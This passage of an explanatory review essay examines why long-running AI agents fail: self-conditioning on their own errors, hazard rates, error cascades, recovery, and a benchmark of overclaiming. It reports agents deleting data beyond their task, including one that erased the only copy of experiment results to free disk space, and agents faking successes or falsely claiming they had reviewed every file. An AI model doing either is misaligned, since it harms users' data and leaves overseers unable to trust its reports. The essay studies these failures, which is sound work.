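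The experiments date from September 2025, and nobody seems to have published a repeat of the planted-error test on the frontier models of late 2026. Sinha and colleagues included some stronger models in another test, which asked each model to add as many numbers as it could in a single reply. GPT-5 managed 2,176 with at least 80% accuracy, and Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432. This shows that reasoning models can execute long sequences, but they had no earlier turns in which to read their own mistakes.

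*Pigeonholing* (2026) comes closer, because it did place earlier mistakes in the context. Performance fell by 10 to 42% after one mistake and by 24 to 62% after five. Models also became more confident after seeing an answer in the context, even an incorrect one. But the mechanism may differ from the one in the running sum. When seven open-weight models answered difficult multiple-choice questions, more than 75% of their wrong choices repeated a mistake already in the context. The running sum brings a new word on each turn, so a model can't get it wrong just by copying an old answer.

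A wrong value carried forward can keep later output wrong even if the model makes no new mistakes. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) gave Qwen3-8B, with thinking turned off, a ledger in which every line began with a counter. The model made no counter errors in 8,000 steps without interference. When Serval added 10 to one counter in the model's history, the model continued counting from the wrong number in all 20 runs and never corrected it. Each new step was correct by the turn-accuracy standard because the model still added one, but every later line was wrong. When a reminder of the true count preceded each message, all 20 runs returned to the correct count within two steps. The reminder came from a program that already knew the correct count, and agents usually have no such program.

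An agent's mistake may have changed a file or a database as well as the text in its history, and removing it from the text doesn't repair the file. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. The task was to fill in a grid, such as a weekly meal plan, after using tools to find the right value for each square. The researchers froze 319 runs in which another model had entered a wrong value, edited the history in different ways, and let the model being tested continue. They scored up to three squares that still needed the right value, usually including the one with the error.

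A truthful note that identified the mistake and gave the correct value raised the score to 66%, compared with 51% for an uninformative note of the same length. When the history instead falsely showed that the agent had entered the correct value, while the grid still held the wrong one, the score fell from 50% to 44%. Deleting mistakes from the history is therefore a risky remedy for self-conditioning, since the agent may need the record of a mistake to repair it. The two edits also differed in ways other than truthfulness, such as whether the information came from a user or from the agent's own action. Every condition left the error in the grid, so the experiment doesn't measure how much the original mistake harmed later work.

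### Do real runs get worse as they go on?

Two studies from 2026 claim that agents deteriorate faster than the formula p^N predicts. Neither shows that mistakes cause further mistakes.

Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, tested ten open-weight models on 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing. They aimed to run each model three times on each task with each of two harnesses, which produced 23,392 runs. With the simpler harness, average success was 76% on tasks estimated to take a human up to 5 minutes, 60% on tasks of 5 to 30 minutes, 51% on tasks of 30 minutes to 2 hours, and 52% on tasks of 2 hours or more.

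They argue that this decline is steeper than geometric for most models, and that errors must therefore be positively correlated. Their baseline assumes that each category is twice as long as the one before, so a model that succeeds on a share p of short tasks should succeed on p² of medium tasks, p⁴ of long ones and p⁸ of very long ones. The next table compares this prediction with the observed rates for four of the models.

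| Model | Short | Medium: predicted / observed | Long: predicted / observed | Very long: predicted / observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B | 76% | 57% / 48% | 33% / 22% | 11% / 34% |
| Mistral Nemo | 54% | 29% / 12% | 8% / 12% | 0.7% / 8% |
| GLM-4.5 Air | 95% | 90% / 90% | 81% / 79% | 66% / 67% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 93% | 86% / 93% | 74% / 85% | 55% / 80% |

Six of the ten models fell below the prediction on medium tasks, two of them barely. Only two did so on long tasks, and none did on very long ones. So the claim holds for most models only between short and medium tasks. The assumption of doubling is also hard to defend, because a very long task takes a person at least 24 times as long as any short one. On that scale, DeepSeek V3 should succeed at most 17% of the time instead of 80%.

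The time a task takes a person is a poor measure of how many steps it takes an agent. Khanal and colleagues, who count each tool call as a step, note that a document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only 4 to 8 calls, while a software task of the same length needs 15 to 25. Between their short and very long categories, the partial-credit score fell from 0.90 to 0.44 for software tasks, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 for document tasks.

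Harder tasks could also explain much of the decline. GLM-4.5 Air stopped before completing the first subtask in 1% of short runs and 25% of very long ones. Khanal and colleagues take this as a sign of correlated errors, but it is more likely that the long tasks were harder from the beginning. The first subtask was the simplest, and a run that fails on it has had little time to accumulate mistakes.

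*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) controls difficulty better by making each step one operation of a fixed kind, such as a ledger entry, an edit to a short string or a tool call that reveals the next link in a chain. It covers 10,664 runs by nine mostly older models, from Llama-3.2-1B to DeepSeek-V3. In the longer runs, average accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third to 0.44 in the last third, and Mittal concludes that the hazard rises.

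But average accuracy at each step includes runs that have already gone wrong, so it doesn't measure the hazard, which is the chance that a run with no errors so far goes wrong at that step. Mittal describes errors as "absorbing states", and in the string-editing task one wrong edit makes all the later strings wrong, however well the model applies the later edits. Average accuracy would therefore fall even if the slip rate never changed.

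Suppose a run has 32 steps, 43% of runs never slip, and the rest have a constant 25% chance of a first slip at each step. If every step after a slip counts as wrong, average accuracy is 58% in the first third and 43% in the last, almost exactly what Mittal found. The two averages are therefore compatible with a constant slip rate, though this doesn't show that the runs divided in that way.

Mittal's tool-use task is better evidence of a rising hazard. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded every time on chains of 4 links, 87% of the time on 8 and 13% on 16. With a constant hazard, its success on 16 links should have been about 76%. Llama-3.3-70B fell from 67% on 8 links to zero on 16. Judging by the percentages, there were probably only about 15 runs for each length, but a gap between 76% and 13% is unlikely to be chance. The later links were riskier, perhaps because of earlier mistakes, but perhaps because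 of the longer history or a limit in the harness.

The hazard can also rise because the work gets harder, as it did in Serval's ledger, where the model had more to remember as the run went on. Besides keeping the counter, the model had to notice when a code had appeared before. The hazard of an error in noticing repeats rose from 0.19% per step before step 200 to 1.1% after it. These figures count only the first such error in each run, so earlier errors of the same kind can't have caused the rise. Repeats that were 5 or 40 steps apart did not become harder to spot. The extra errors involved repeats that were 150 or 300 steps apart, which could only occur later in the run, and new codes that the model wrongly reported as old.

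### How much depends on recovery

The cause of a rising error rate matters because only some causes lower the chance of a flawless run. In *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) found that when models reasoned through puzzles that require exact tracking of a changing state, an error at one step made an error at the next more likely. For a given average error rate, such clustering makes flawless runs more common because it concentrates the errors in fewer runs. Suppose that a model errs on 20% of steps that follow an error and 2% of the others, which averages 2.4% over a long run. Then 36% of 50-step runs would contain no errors, compared with 29% if errors occurred independently at the average rate.

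Guo and colleagues also propose that the slip rate rises by about a tenth of a percentage point with each step, even if every earlier step was correct. Such a rise would lower the chance of a flawless run, especially in longer runs. However, they inferred it from the decline in success with depth and did not directly measure the slip rate when all earlier steps were correct.

Errors that follow the first one become important when the agent can recover. The three-state model of Wang and colleagues, in which a run is clean, contaminated or lost, shows how much recovery matters. Let q be the chance per step that a clean run becomes contaminated, r the chance that a contaminated run becomes clean again, and b the chance that it is lost. The chances of moving from each state (row) to each state (column) are then:

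| From | To clean | To contaminated | To lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 − q | q | 0 |
| Contaminated | r | 1 − r − b | b |
| Lost | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Raising this matrix to the 100th power gives the chance of being in each state after 100 steps. The next table uses Wang and colleagues' illustrative values for q (3%) and b (5%). The first and last rows also use their values for r, and the middle two rows use values in between.

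| Recovery per step, r | Contaminated runs eventually repaired | Clean after 100 steps | In error but recoverable | Not lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 5% | 6% | 11% |
| 5% | 50% | 23% | 8% | 31% |
| 10% | 67% | 36% | 8% | 44% |
| 25% | 83% | 58% | 6% | 64% |

The second column accounts for most of the change. A contaminated run eventually becomes either clean or lost, and the chance that it becomes clean first is r/(r + b). When the recovery rate r is 25%, this chance is five in six, so only one slip in six is fatal. A slip rate of 3% then does roughly as much lasting damage as a rate of 0.5% with no recovery. Even raising r from 0 to 5% brings survival to 31%, the same as halving the slip rate with no recovery.

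A run that is "not lost" can still end with an uncorrected error, which may make the result wrong. The column for clean runs is therefore usually closer to a success rate.

In this model, self-conditioning would affect r and b, because an agent with its own mistakes in context may be slower to repair them or more likely to do something irreversible. If self-conditioning reduced r from 25% to 10%, survival after 100 steps would fall from 64% to 44%, even though agents in clean runs would slip no more often than before.

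### How the hazard can rise in a run and fall across a benchmark

Self-conditioning seems to conflict with the benchmark curves, in which the hazard is constant or falls as tasks get longer. Ord has since accepted, based on Gus Hamilton's analysis, that the hazard probably falls. But a mixture of easy and hard tasks can make a constant hazard look like a falling one, and it can also hide a rising hazard.

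The combined hazard on a benchmark can fall even while the hazard within each run rises. For example, a benchmark might have equal numbers of easy and hard tasks, with a hazard that starts at 0.2% per step on the easy tasks and 4% on the hard ones, then climbs steadily on both until it has doubled by step 100. The combined hazard is 2.1% at the first step. By step 100, nearly every run on a hard task has failed, so almost all the surviving runs are on easy tasks and the combined hazard is about 0.4%, a fall of four fifths.

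Mittal's projections seem to show the same effect. They give success rates of 42% for 8 steps, 30% for 30 and 24% for 100, and an average per-step reliability of 0.61. If every task had that reliability, the success rate at 8 steps would be 2%. The projections make sense if they average over easy and hard combinations of model and task, each with its own constant reliability. The implied hazard falls from about 10% per step over the first 8 steps to about 0.3% per step between 30 and 100.

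Measuring task length in human working time, as Ord's half-life does, can also produce a falling hazard, because an agent may not need twice as many steps for a task that takes a person twice as long. Suppose the number of steps grows with the square root of human time, so that a task four times as long needs only twice as many steps. A constant hazard per step would then give a Weibull curve with a shape parameter of 0.5 when plotted against human time. METR's usual curve for Claude Opus 4.6 gives 0.49. Nobody has shown that steps grow this way, so the match may well be a coincidence, but the example shows that a falling hazard per minute is compatible with a constant or even rising hazard per step.

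*Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* proposes that human time might measure a task's difficulty, much as a chess rating measures an opponent's strength, rather than the number of hurdles in the task. If the agent has strength h and the task has strength t, the agent succeeds with probability h/(h + t). This is METR's logistic curve with β equal to 1, and it fits the data about as well as a constant hazard. The model has no steps, so it makes no prediction about whether one mistake leads to another.

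Answering this requires looking inside the runs, where difficulty can also mislead. Wang and colleagues cite an analysis of GPT-4 in SWE-agent, a coding harness, in which edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after one had failed. The failed edit may have confused the model, or the file may just have been difficult. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* addresses part of this problem by separating new faults from the consequences of earlier ones.

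Repeated runs of the same task are more informative, because differences in difficulty between tasks can't explain differences between the runs. Wang and colleagues also cite a study of Toolathlon, a benchmark of tool use, that compared runs by the same model on the same task. After a tool call that departed from the standard route, the next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to depart from it too. But a departure isn't always a mistake, and an agent that has taken an unusual but valid route will often need an unusual next step.

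## Where do long runs first go wrong, and does the agent notice?

The most detailed evidence comes from *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, in which annotators looked for the first mistake in each of 2,518 agent runs. Agents solved the task in only 30.5% of the runs where annotators found a mistake. They eventually noticed most of these mistakes, usually because of an error message, but the agents that noticed recovered no more often than those that didn't. The researchers released many of the annotated runs as a benchmark called TRAVERSE.

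### What counts as a first mistake

The runs come from three domains. In software engineering (565 runs), agents fix reported problems in real code repositories. In computer use (1,851 runs), they work in a command-line terminal rather than a graphical interface. In science (102 runs), they analyse biological data. Runs average about 30 steps in the first two domains and 10 in science. The software and terminal runs used models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, so the rates may differ for late-2026 models.

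A step counts as an error if it is a decision that changes something rather than only reading information, is wrong given the evidence the agent had at the time, and takes the task away from any path that could still solve it. The last condition can't be meant literally, because it would rule out recovery, and agents recovered from errors in 343 runs.

Two annotators independently searched each run for errors, and a third settled disagreements. Cohen's kappa between the first two (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect) was 0.77 on whether a run contained an error and 0.73 on which step contained the earliest one.

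This definition misses much carelessness. If an agent never runs a test, the annotators have no step to mark. They can see an untested assumption only once the agent acts on it. An action that destroys something the task didn't need may not count as an error.

Annotators found no mistake in 588 of the failed runs (43%). The study describes these as failures that build up gradually, without a single turning point. Some may instead have happened because the agent didn't do something, such as try its program on an unusual input, but we can't tell how many from the labels.

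### How often agents recover

To interpret the 30.5% recovery rate, we need to know how often agents succeed when they make no marked mistake. The next table compares the two rates, with some figures calculated from the study's published counts and percentages.

| Domain | Solved, with a marked mistake | Solved, with no marked mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 72% | about 76% |
| Computer use (terminal) | 19% | about 51% |
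| Science | about 5% | about 78% |
| All runs | 30.5% | 58% |

A marked mistake made little difference to the success rate in software engineering, but on terminal tasks it was associated with a drop of about 32 percentage points. Terminal tasks supplied nearly three quarters of the runs with a marked mistake, so the overall figure of 69.5% of runs never rescued mostly reflects those tasks.

The rates also depend on how researchers chose the runs. Many of the software and terminal runs come from *CodeTracer* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026), which excluded timed-out runs and 1,958 successful runs of fewer than ten steps. These exclusions suit a study of how failures develop, but the remaining runs don't show how often agents succeed or recover in ordinary use.

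### Noticing a mistake without repairing it

The TRAVERSE study used a language model to check whether agents noticed their first mistake, based on the reasoning that followed it. In 38.5% of the runs, the agent never acknowledged that anything had gone wrong. When an agent did notice, it was usually reacting to an error message. When nothing was visibly broken, agents caught the mistake about one time in seven.

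After a first mistake, the agent didn't recover in 69.5% of runs, didn't notice in 38.5% and carried on regardless in 72.6%. The study calls the combination of all three a "failure signature". It occurred in only 13.7% of these runs, compared with the roughly 19% expected if the three were unrelated. In a typical failure, therefore, the agent learns that something is wrong but still doesn't solve the task, rather than continuing in complete ignorance.

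The overlap is so small because results differed by domain. Software agents missed 76% of their first mistakes but usually solved the task anyway. Terminal agents rarely recovered, even though they missed only about a quarter of their first mistakes, judging by the overall rate.

The study attributes this to feedback. A code repository often has tests, and a failing test can lead an agent to repair a fault without recognising it as its own mistake. A passing test then confirms that the repair worked. A terminal shows when a command has failed, but there is often no test of whether the whole task has been done correctly.

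This is plausible, but the study didn't vary the feedback while keeping the tasks the same. The terminal tasks also seem to be harder, since agents solved only about half of them even without a marked mistake. And agents may notice more of their mistakes in software than the logs show, because OpenHands, a harness used only for the software runs, doesn't record the agent's reasoning.

Within each domain, noticing the mistake made almost no difference to recovery. Software agents recovered 76% of the time whether or not they had noticed it. These figures presumably cover fewer runs than the 72% in the table. Terminal agents recovered 18% of the time when they had noticed and 16% when they hadn't. Pooling the domains makes noticing look harmful, but only because most of the noticing happened in the terminal, where recovery was rare.

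This suggests that a higher detection rate would not be enough for terminal agents, which often notice a mistake but can't fix it. It doesn't prove that noticing is useless, because agents mainly notice mistakes that produce error messages, and those may be harder to repair than the ones they miss.

Li and colleagues found a similar gap between gathering evidence and using it. They sorted agents' steps into correct changes, useful exploration and ineffective steps. Ineffective steps made up 22% of steps in solved runs and 40% in unsolved ones, while the share of correct changes fell from 30% to 21%. Exploration remained fairly useful even in unsolved runs, where agents often looked in the right places but then made the wrong change.

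Raising the step limit did not help much either. GPT-5 solved 39% of tasks within 10 steps and 47% within 40, but did no better with a limit of 150 or more. Claude Sonnet 4 rose from 38% at 40 steps to 42% at 100, then stopped improving. Many agents had probably finished by then, correctly or not. But Li and colleagues also saw agents settle on a wrong explanation early and spend the extra steps on repeated searches and trial edits.

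### Root faults and their consequences

Dozens of mistakes in a log can follow from one false belief, so the TRAVERSE study separated root faults, which start a new problem, from cascades, which result from an earlier mistake. Annotators first decided which steps were mistakes. A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then labeled 6,967 mistakes from the software and terminal runs as root faults or cascades and assigned each to one of 88 categories in ten families. The next table shows six of the families, with approximate root-fault counts calculated from the percentages.

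| Family | Example | Share of all mistakes | Share that are root faults | Root faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action | Repeating a rejected command | 45.1% | 35% | 1,100 |
| Planning | Choosing an approach that can't work | 24.0% | 46% | 770 |
| Reasoning | Believing something untrue about the code | 10.8% | 69% | 520 |
| Tools and environment | Assuming that a program is installed | 6.9% | 75% | 360 |
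| Verification | Using too weak a test | 2.6% | 43% | 80 |
| Memory | Losing track of an earlier fact | 1.2% | 74% | 60 |

Rejected commands and repeated actions are the most visible mistakes, but they usually result from an earlier one. Suppose an agent wrongly assumes a program is installed and then enters five commands that depend on it. All five fail because of one assumption the agent could have tested at the start. Planning and reasoning faults account for 46% of first mistakes but only 35% of all mistakes. Action faults make up 24% of first mistakes and 45% of all mistakes.

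The study concludes that failures start with reasoning and planning faults and that action faults are mostly downstream. That is fair as a comparison of rates, but action faults are so common that they are still the largest group of root faults in absolute numbers. For example, an agent can understand the task and still edit the wrong file.

The low share of verification faults may understate how often agents skip checks, because a skipped check usually leaves no step to label. Its effects may be labeled as a different fault, such as a false assumption or a premature claim that the work is done.

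The labels aren't reliable enough for a separate count of the categories that most resemble carelessness, such as "unchecked state" or "no verification". When a second model classified the same mistakes, it agreed with the first at a kappa of 0.66 on the family and 0.64 on whether a mistake was a root fault or a cascade, but only 0.30 on the exact category. The broad division is therefore reasonably stable, but a ranking of the 88 categories could look quite different with another judge.

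### Unchecked assumptions about the state of the system

In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) approached the same problem by making short tasks longer. Their benchmark, HORIZON, covers web browsing, operating systems, databases and simulated robot arms. For the web and operating-system tasks, they started with ones GPT-5-mini solved every time, then either added more necessary steps or combined several tasks into one. Success fell sharply in every domain as the tasks grew, although the agents could do the original tasks.

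In the robot experiment, the Claude model's success rate fell from 96% on the shortest tasks to 26%, 11% and then 4% as the tasks became longer. If the risk of failure per step had stayed constant, doubling the task length would have lowered success only to about 93%. But the agent had to write its whole plan before the robot moved, so it couldn't see or correct errors. The experiment is therefore better evidence about planning without feedback than about how slips gradually accumulate during a run.

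HORIZON describes how false assumptions carry through a run. An agent may assume something about file ownership, the current directory or its own progress without checking. It then relies on that assumption in later steps and reads new results as confirmation. The steps can be consistent with one another even though the assumption is wrong.

In one of the operating-system examples, an agent lists the files in a directory and sends the list to a text file, so the screen shows nothing. The agent takes the blank screen to mean that the directory is empty and answers that there are zero files. It could have checked this with one command by opening the text file.

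Wang, Bai and colleagues used a language model to label the 1,995 failures among 3,132 runs. False assumptions accounted for 1.4% of GPT failures and 5.4% of Claude failures on web tasks, and 7.5% of GPT failures on database tasks. Planning errors were much more common and made up 37% to 95% of failures, depending on the domain.

Untested beliefs are probably more common than those figures suggest, because HORIZON spreads them over several categories. For example, if a command fails because the agent lacks permission and the agent carries on, HORIZON classifies this as an environment failure, even though the agent also assumed, without checking, that the command had worked. Environment failures made up 44% of the Claude model's failures on operating-system tasks.

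HORIZON assigned the label "history error accumulation", which covers early mistakes that spread through later work, to only 0.1% of operating-system failures and to no other failures. The TRAVERSE study classed more than half of all mistakes as cascades. These results are compatible because HORIZON looks for the main cause of a failed run, whereas TRAVERSE labels every mistake in it, including the many that can follow from a single first error.

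HORIZON's labels also had little human checking. Two experts labelled 40 failed runs and agreed with a kappa of 0.61, while the model judge agreed with one human annotator at 0.84. The higher agreement may mean that the judge learned that annotator's reading of the categories, so the reported shares are best treated as rough estimates.

### Does one error cause the next?

In the TRAVERSE study's software runs, a step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. In the terminal runs, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. The study interprets this as errors spreading through the run. Errors could spread through the text the model reads, as in the self-conditioning experiments, or through a damaged file or database.

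But hard tasks could produce the same numbers even if errors didn't spread from one step to the next. Suppose that one terminal run in six is so hard that the agent errs on 60% of its steps, that it errs on 1% of steps in the other runs, and that within each run an error doesn't make the next step more likely to be wrong. Across all the runs, a step after a wrong one would still be wrong 55% of the time, and a step after a correct one 5.4% of the time, which is close to what the study found. The proportions are invented, and in real runs the difficulty can also change when the agent reaches a part it can't do.

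The labelling may also strengthen the pattern. For failed runs, the annotators in Li and colleagues' study started from the failing test and traced the error backwards, asking at each stage which earlier decision had led to it, a method designed to find chains of errors. The TRAVERSE researchers verified and standardised labels from existing datasets rather than labelling the runs from scratch. Repetition also adds to the effect, since an agent that enters the same bad command five times produces four cases of an error following an error.

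Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that reading and labeling finished logs can't show whether an error caused a failure or merely tends to occur in failed runs. They point to an earlier analysis of multi-agent systems in which verification failures were also frequent in successful runs. To establish the cause, they say, researchers should resume a saved run with only its history changed, as in the meal-plan experiment.

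Restoring a saved state exactly is harder than it sounds. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools sometimes failed at random, then restored five copies of each. The copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. They differed because the snapshot left out the position in the random number sequence. Comparing the copies only with one another would not have revealed the error.

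*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) tested up to three corrections for each step in 1,299 failed runs. In 42.7% of the runs, it found a single correction that turned failure into success. This seems to support the idea that many failures depend on one step. However, the tasks were mostly short, and the system reran the later steps only for the programming tasks. For the others, a model predicted the outcome. Even a real success would show only that a better step could rescue the run, not that the run went wrong at the original step.

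*ChainSWE* (Jin, Tung and colleagues, 2026) is the best test of inherited error. It tested seven models, under three ways of managing context, on 304 bugs from real Python projects, grouped into 100 chains of related bugs. In one condition, each bug came in a repository where the earlier bugs in the chain had been correctly fixed. In the other, the agent worked on the repository as its own earlier fixes had left it. Both conditions used the same bugs, so bug difficulty can't explain any difference in results.

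Agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when working in a correct repository and 36.5% when working in one that contained their own earlier changes. All 21 combinations of model and context management did worse in the agents' own repository. The first bug in each chain is identical in both conditions, so the drop comes from the later bugs, where the fix rate must have fallen by about 33 percentage points.

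The results for whole chains show the clustering. The average chain has three bugs. If successes were independent, agents working in correct repositories would complete 0.589³, or 20%, of the chains, and they did complete 20%. In their own repositories, they would complete 0.365³, or about 5%, but they completed 17%. Agents that began well could usually continue, while a bad early fix tended to make later ones fail too.

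In one chain, the official fix for an early bug changed four files, but the agent also rewrote three unrelated ones. A later bug involved two of those files, and all eight of its tests failed. In another chain, the agent edited only the two files named in the bug report and left out three supporting changes that later work needed. That omission is harder to call careless, because the bug report didn't mention the other files.

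Carrying the conversation over from one bug to the next made almost no difference. Agents fixed 36.9% of bugs with the earlier conversation and 36.5% without it. The harm seems to have come through the code rather than from the agent reading about its earlier mistakes, although useful context could have offset some of the damage from self-conditioning. The comparison with correct repositories is imperfect because those repositories also contained the official tests for earlier bugs, which may have helped the agents. It is still much stronger evidence than the error-after-error rates that a mistake left in place makes later work fail.

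### Failures that look finished

In the TRAVERSE study, most failed software and terminal runs ended with a step that annotators had labelled correct. The study calls these failures silent and gives their share of failed runs as 84.1% in its text and 83.5% in a figure. Silent failures made up 70.7% of failed software runs and 87.6% of failed terminal runs.

The measure is less dramatic than it sounds. A failed run with no marked mistake counts as silent by definition, because all its steps are labelled "correct". In runs that do have a marked mistake, only about one step in five is wrong, so a step picked at random would be labelled correct about 80% of the time. The figure shows that the end of a log is a poor place to look for the fault, but the earlier steps may still have contained a warning.

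A run can also pass its final test and still do serious damage. In one TRAVERSE run, the disk filled up while an agent was building a software project. To make room, the agent deleted the largest directory it could find, then completed the build, and the benchmark scored the task as solved. The directory held the only copy of the results of a long-running experiment. The agent had assumed that nobody needed those files, and the task's test didn't check that assumption.

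In a safety audit, the researchers found 65 unsafe actions, mainly overwritten files, deleted data and destroyed databases. None was necessary for the task, three quarters were irreversible, and in 97% of cases the agent did not acknowledge any risk. Only 3 to 14 of the 1,147 solved runs included an irreversible, destructive action, depending on which model did the judging. The researchers also found agents that had faked a successful result.

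More than half of the unsafe actions (54%) were on steps that the annotators had labelled correct. This is because a step counted as an error only if it led away from solving the task, and deleting someone else's data may bring the solution closer. An agent could therefore get a passing score without a single labelled error and still have done something its user would never have allowed.

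## How often do agents skip work and report it as done?

An agent overclaims when it reports work that its own log shows it did not do, as in the 80-file review in Russell's story. In 36% of runs on a benchmark designed to measure overclaiming, agents falsely claimed to have reviewed every file. In a random sample of reports from real coding sessions, 37% contained at least one false or unsupported claim. The two figures measure different things, since the second counts any such claim about the work, including a claim that a fix works when it doesn't.

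### A benchmark of file reviews

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) describes OverclaimBench, a benchmark of five tasks. Each task requires an agent to review a folder of files and write a one-page brief. The researchers planted one to four serious defects in each folder.

| Task | Files | Planted defects | Example of a defect |
|---|---|---|---|
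| Security audit of a billing service | 100 | 4 | The service stores full card numbers |
| Review of infrastructure settings | 100 | 1 | A fraud alarm can't trigger its response |
| Release decision for a payments service | 221 | 4 | A batch request checks permission for the first account only |
| Review of mathematical proofs | 240 | 3 | A proof contains an incorrect step |
| Planning a software team's next few weeks | 519 | 3 | A nightly backup reports success while failing |

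The tasks are long but feasible. No tools are broken, no files are missing, and the prompts don't encourage cheating. Among the proprietary models, even the smallest context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) could hold the largest folder, which would fill 76% of it. The prompts ask the agent to explain how it scoped its review, so it has an obvious place to mention anything it left out.

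Eight proprietary models ran in their makers' command-line tools, such as Claude Code and Codex, and four open-weight models ran in Claude Code. Each model attempted each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code reviews. This left 1,140 runs.

A program determined which files an agent had read by searching its tool results for lines that occur in only one file. One such line was enough for the file to count as touched, but the file's name alone was not. The program also counted anything read by the agent's subagents, which are helper agents that take on part of the work.

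If a run left any file untouched, a language model compared the agent's final message and saved report with the list of untouched files. It then classified the report by whether the agent had admitted the gap, left it undisclosed or falsely claimed a complete review. Smyth and colleagues call reports in the last two groups misleading.

### Unread files and false claims

Agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of runs. In 52.8% of these incomplete runs the agent claimed a complete review, and in another 27.5% it didn't say the review was incomplete. Counting both, 80.4% of the reports on incomplete reviews were misleading. The next table gives the results by model, with some percentages calculated from the published counts.

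| Model | Runs that touched every file | Incomplete runs: gap admitted | Incomplete runs: gap undisclosed | Incomplete runs: complete review claimed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 41% | 0% | 59% |
| GLM-5.3 | 40% | 35% | 13% | 52% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 40% | 33% | 8% | 58% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 25% | 2% | 74% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18% | 24% | 66% | 10% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 43% | 18% | 9% | 74% |
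| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25% | 17% | 19% | 64% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 15% | 30% | 55% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33% | 15% | 22% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 18% | 10% | 56% | 34% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41% | 5% | 37% | 58% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 22% | 4% | 40% | 56% |

The share of misleading reports ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. When its work was incomplete, Opus 5 either said so or claimed it was complete, whereas Grok-4.6 usually didn't mention the gap.

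In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 opened only one of the 240 proof files but reported that it had read all of them in full. In another, Claude Opus 5 left 46 of 221 files unopened but wrote that it had read them all, "not a sample". Agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as those that had read nearly all of it.

On these tasks, an agent's claim of complete review was therefore poor evidence that it had read every file. Only 366 runs touched every file, while 409 others falsely claimed to have read everything. Even if all 366 also claimed a complete review, fewer than half of such claims were true.

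The reports that didn't disclose a gap are more open to dispute. A competent reviewer might search a large folder for likely problems instead of reading every file, and a one-page brief has little room for a list of exclusions. One GPT-5.6-terra agent reported that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules". This was true, but the agent had not opened 85 of them, and compiling a file doesn't show its contents to the model. Many readers would assume that the agent had reviewed every module. Excusing all the reports with undisclosed gaps would still leave 409 explicit false claims.

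The language model that sorted the reports was fairly consistent. Smyth and colleagues ran it eight times on each incomplete review, and all eight verdicts agreed in 91% of cases. Most disagreements were about whether an agent had made a false claim or had just not mentioned the files it skipped. Consistent verdicts can still be wrong, but the model was given a list of the untouched files, so it didn't have to work out what the agent had read.

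The benchmark counts a file as touched if the agent has seen at least one line of it, so it also misses a good deal of skipping. In 17.8% of the runs that touched every file, the agent read less than half of the lines. One GPT-5.6-sol agent, whose review the benchmark counts as complete, reported that it had read all 240 proofs and checked their steps, though only 57% of the lines had appeared in its tool results.

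### The defects that agents missed

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the planted defects, while agents that touched every file missed 32.4%. Agents that left a gap without disclosing it missed 42.0%, and those that admitted a gap missed 76.8%.

The honest agents missed the most defects, partly because many of the admissions came from the proof review, whose defects are unusually hard to spot. The other comparisons have a similar weakness because the groups contain different mixes of tasks and models. The gap between 58.2% and 32.4% is therefore not a clean measure of the effect of skipping files. A more direct comparison is based on whether the agent had fully read the evidence for each defect. Agents reported 83.2% of the defects whose evidence they had fully read and 1.8% of the rest.

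When an agent admits that it skipped work, the user knows where to look next. In one proof review, Claude Opus 5 said that it had read 74 of the 240 proofs line by line and named 113 unread ones as the main gap, so a user could give those to someone else. Across the benchmark, agents missed 1,702 defects, counting each run separately, and 58% of these misses came with misleading reports that gave the user no such warning.

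An agent can read a file without checking it properly. Smyth and colleagues asked a model to sign off on a single faulty proof. In the reports that approved it, the model restated the faulty step in its usual, correct form without mentioning the change. It also said that every step had a justification, although the faulty step had none. Smyth and colleagues suggest that the model may reconstruct a familiar argument instead of checking the one on the page. In the terms used earlier, the agent carried out the check but had a low detection rate, and its report made the check look reliable.

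### How far the benchmark's rates apply elsewhere

The researchers designed the tasks to bring out overclaiming. They used large, nested folders and spread the evidence for many defects across several files, partly because simpler folders did not reliably produce the behaviour. Real repositories are often large and nested too, so the results were not caused by setting an impossible task. But an agent with ten files to read may overclaim much less often, and the 67.9% figure does not estimate how often agents skip files in general.

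Behaviour also varied strongly between the five tasks. Twenty runs per model give a good picture of each task, but the 1,140 runs still cover only five tasks. The researchers developed the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which could have made them unusually hard for Claude models, though Opus 5 still produced the smallest share of misleading reports.

A model's result can also depend on which company serves it. DeepSeek-V4-Flash missed 61% of the defects through one provider and 42% through another. Smyth and colleagues also point out that a model may behave differently when a task looks like a test. If models are more honest in that case, the rates could be higher in ordinary use on similar tasks.

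### Giving part of the work to subagents

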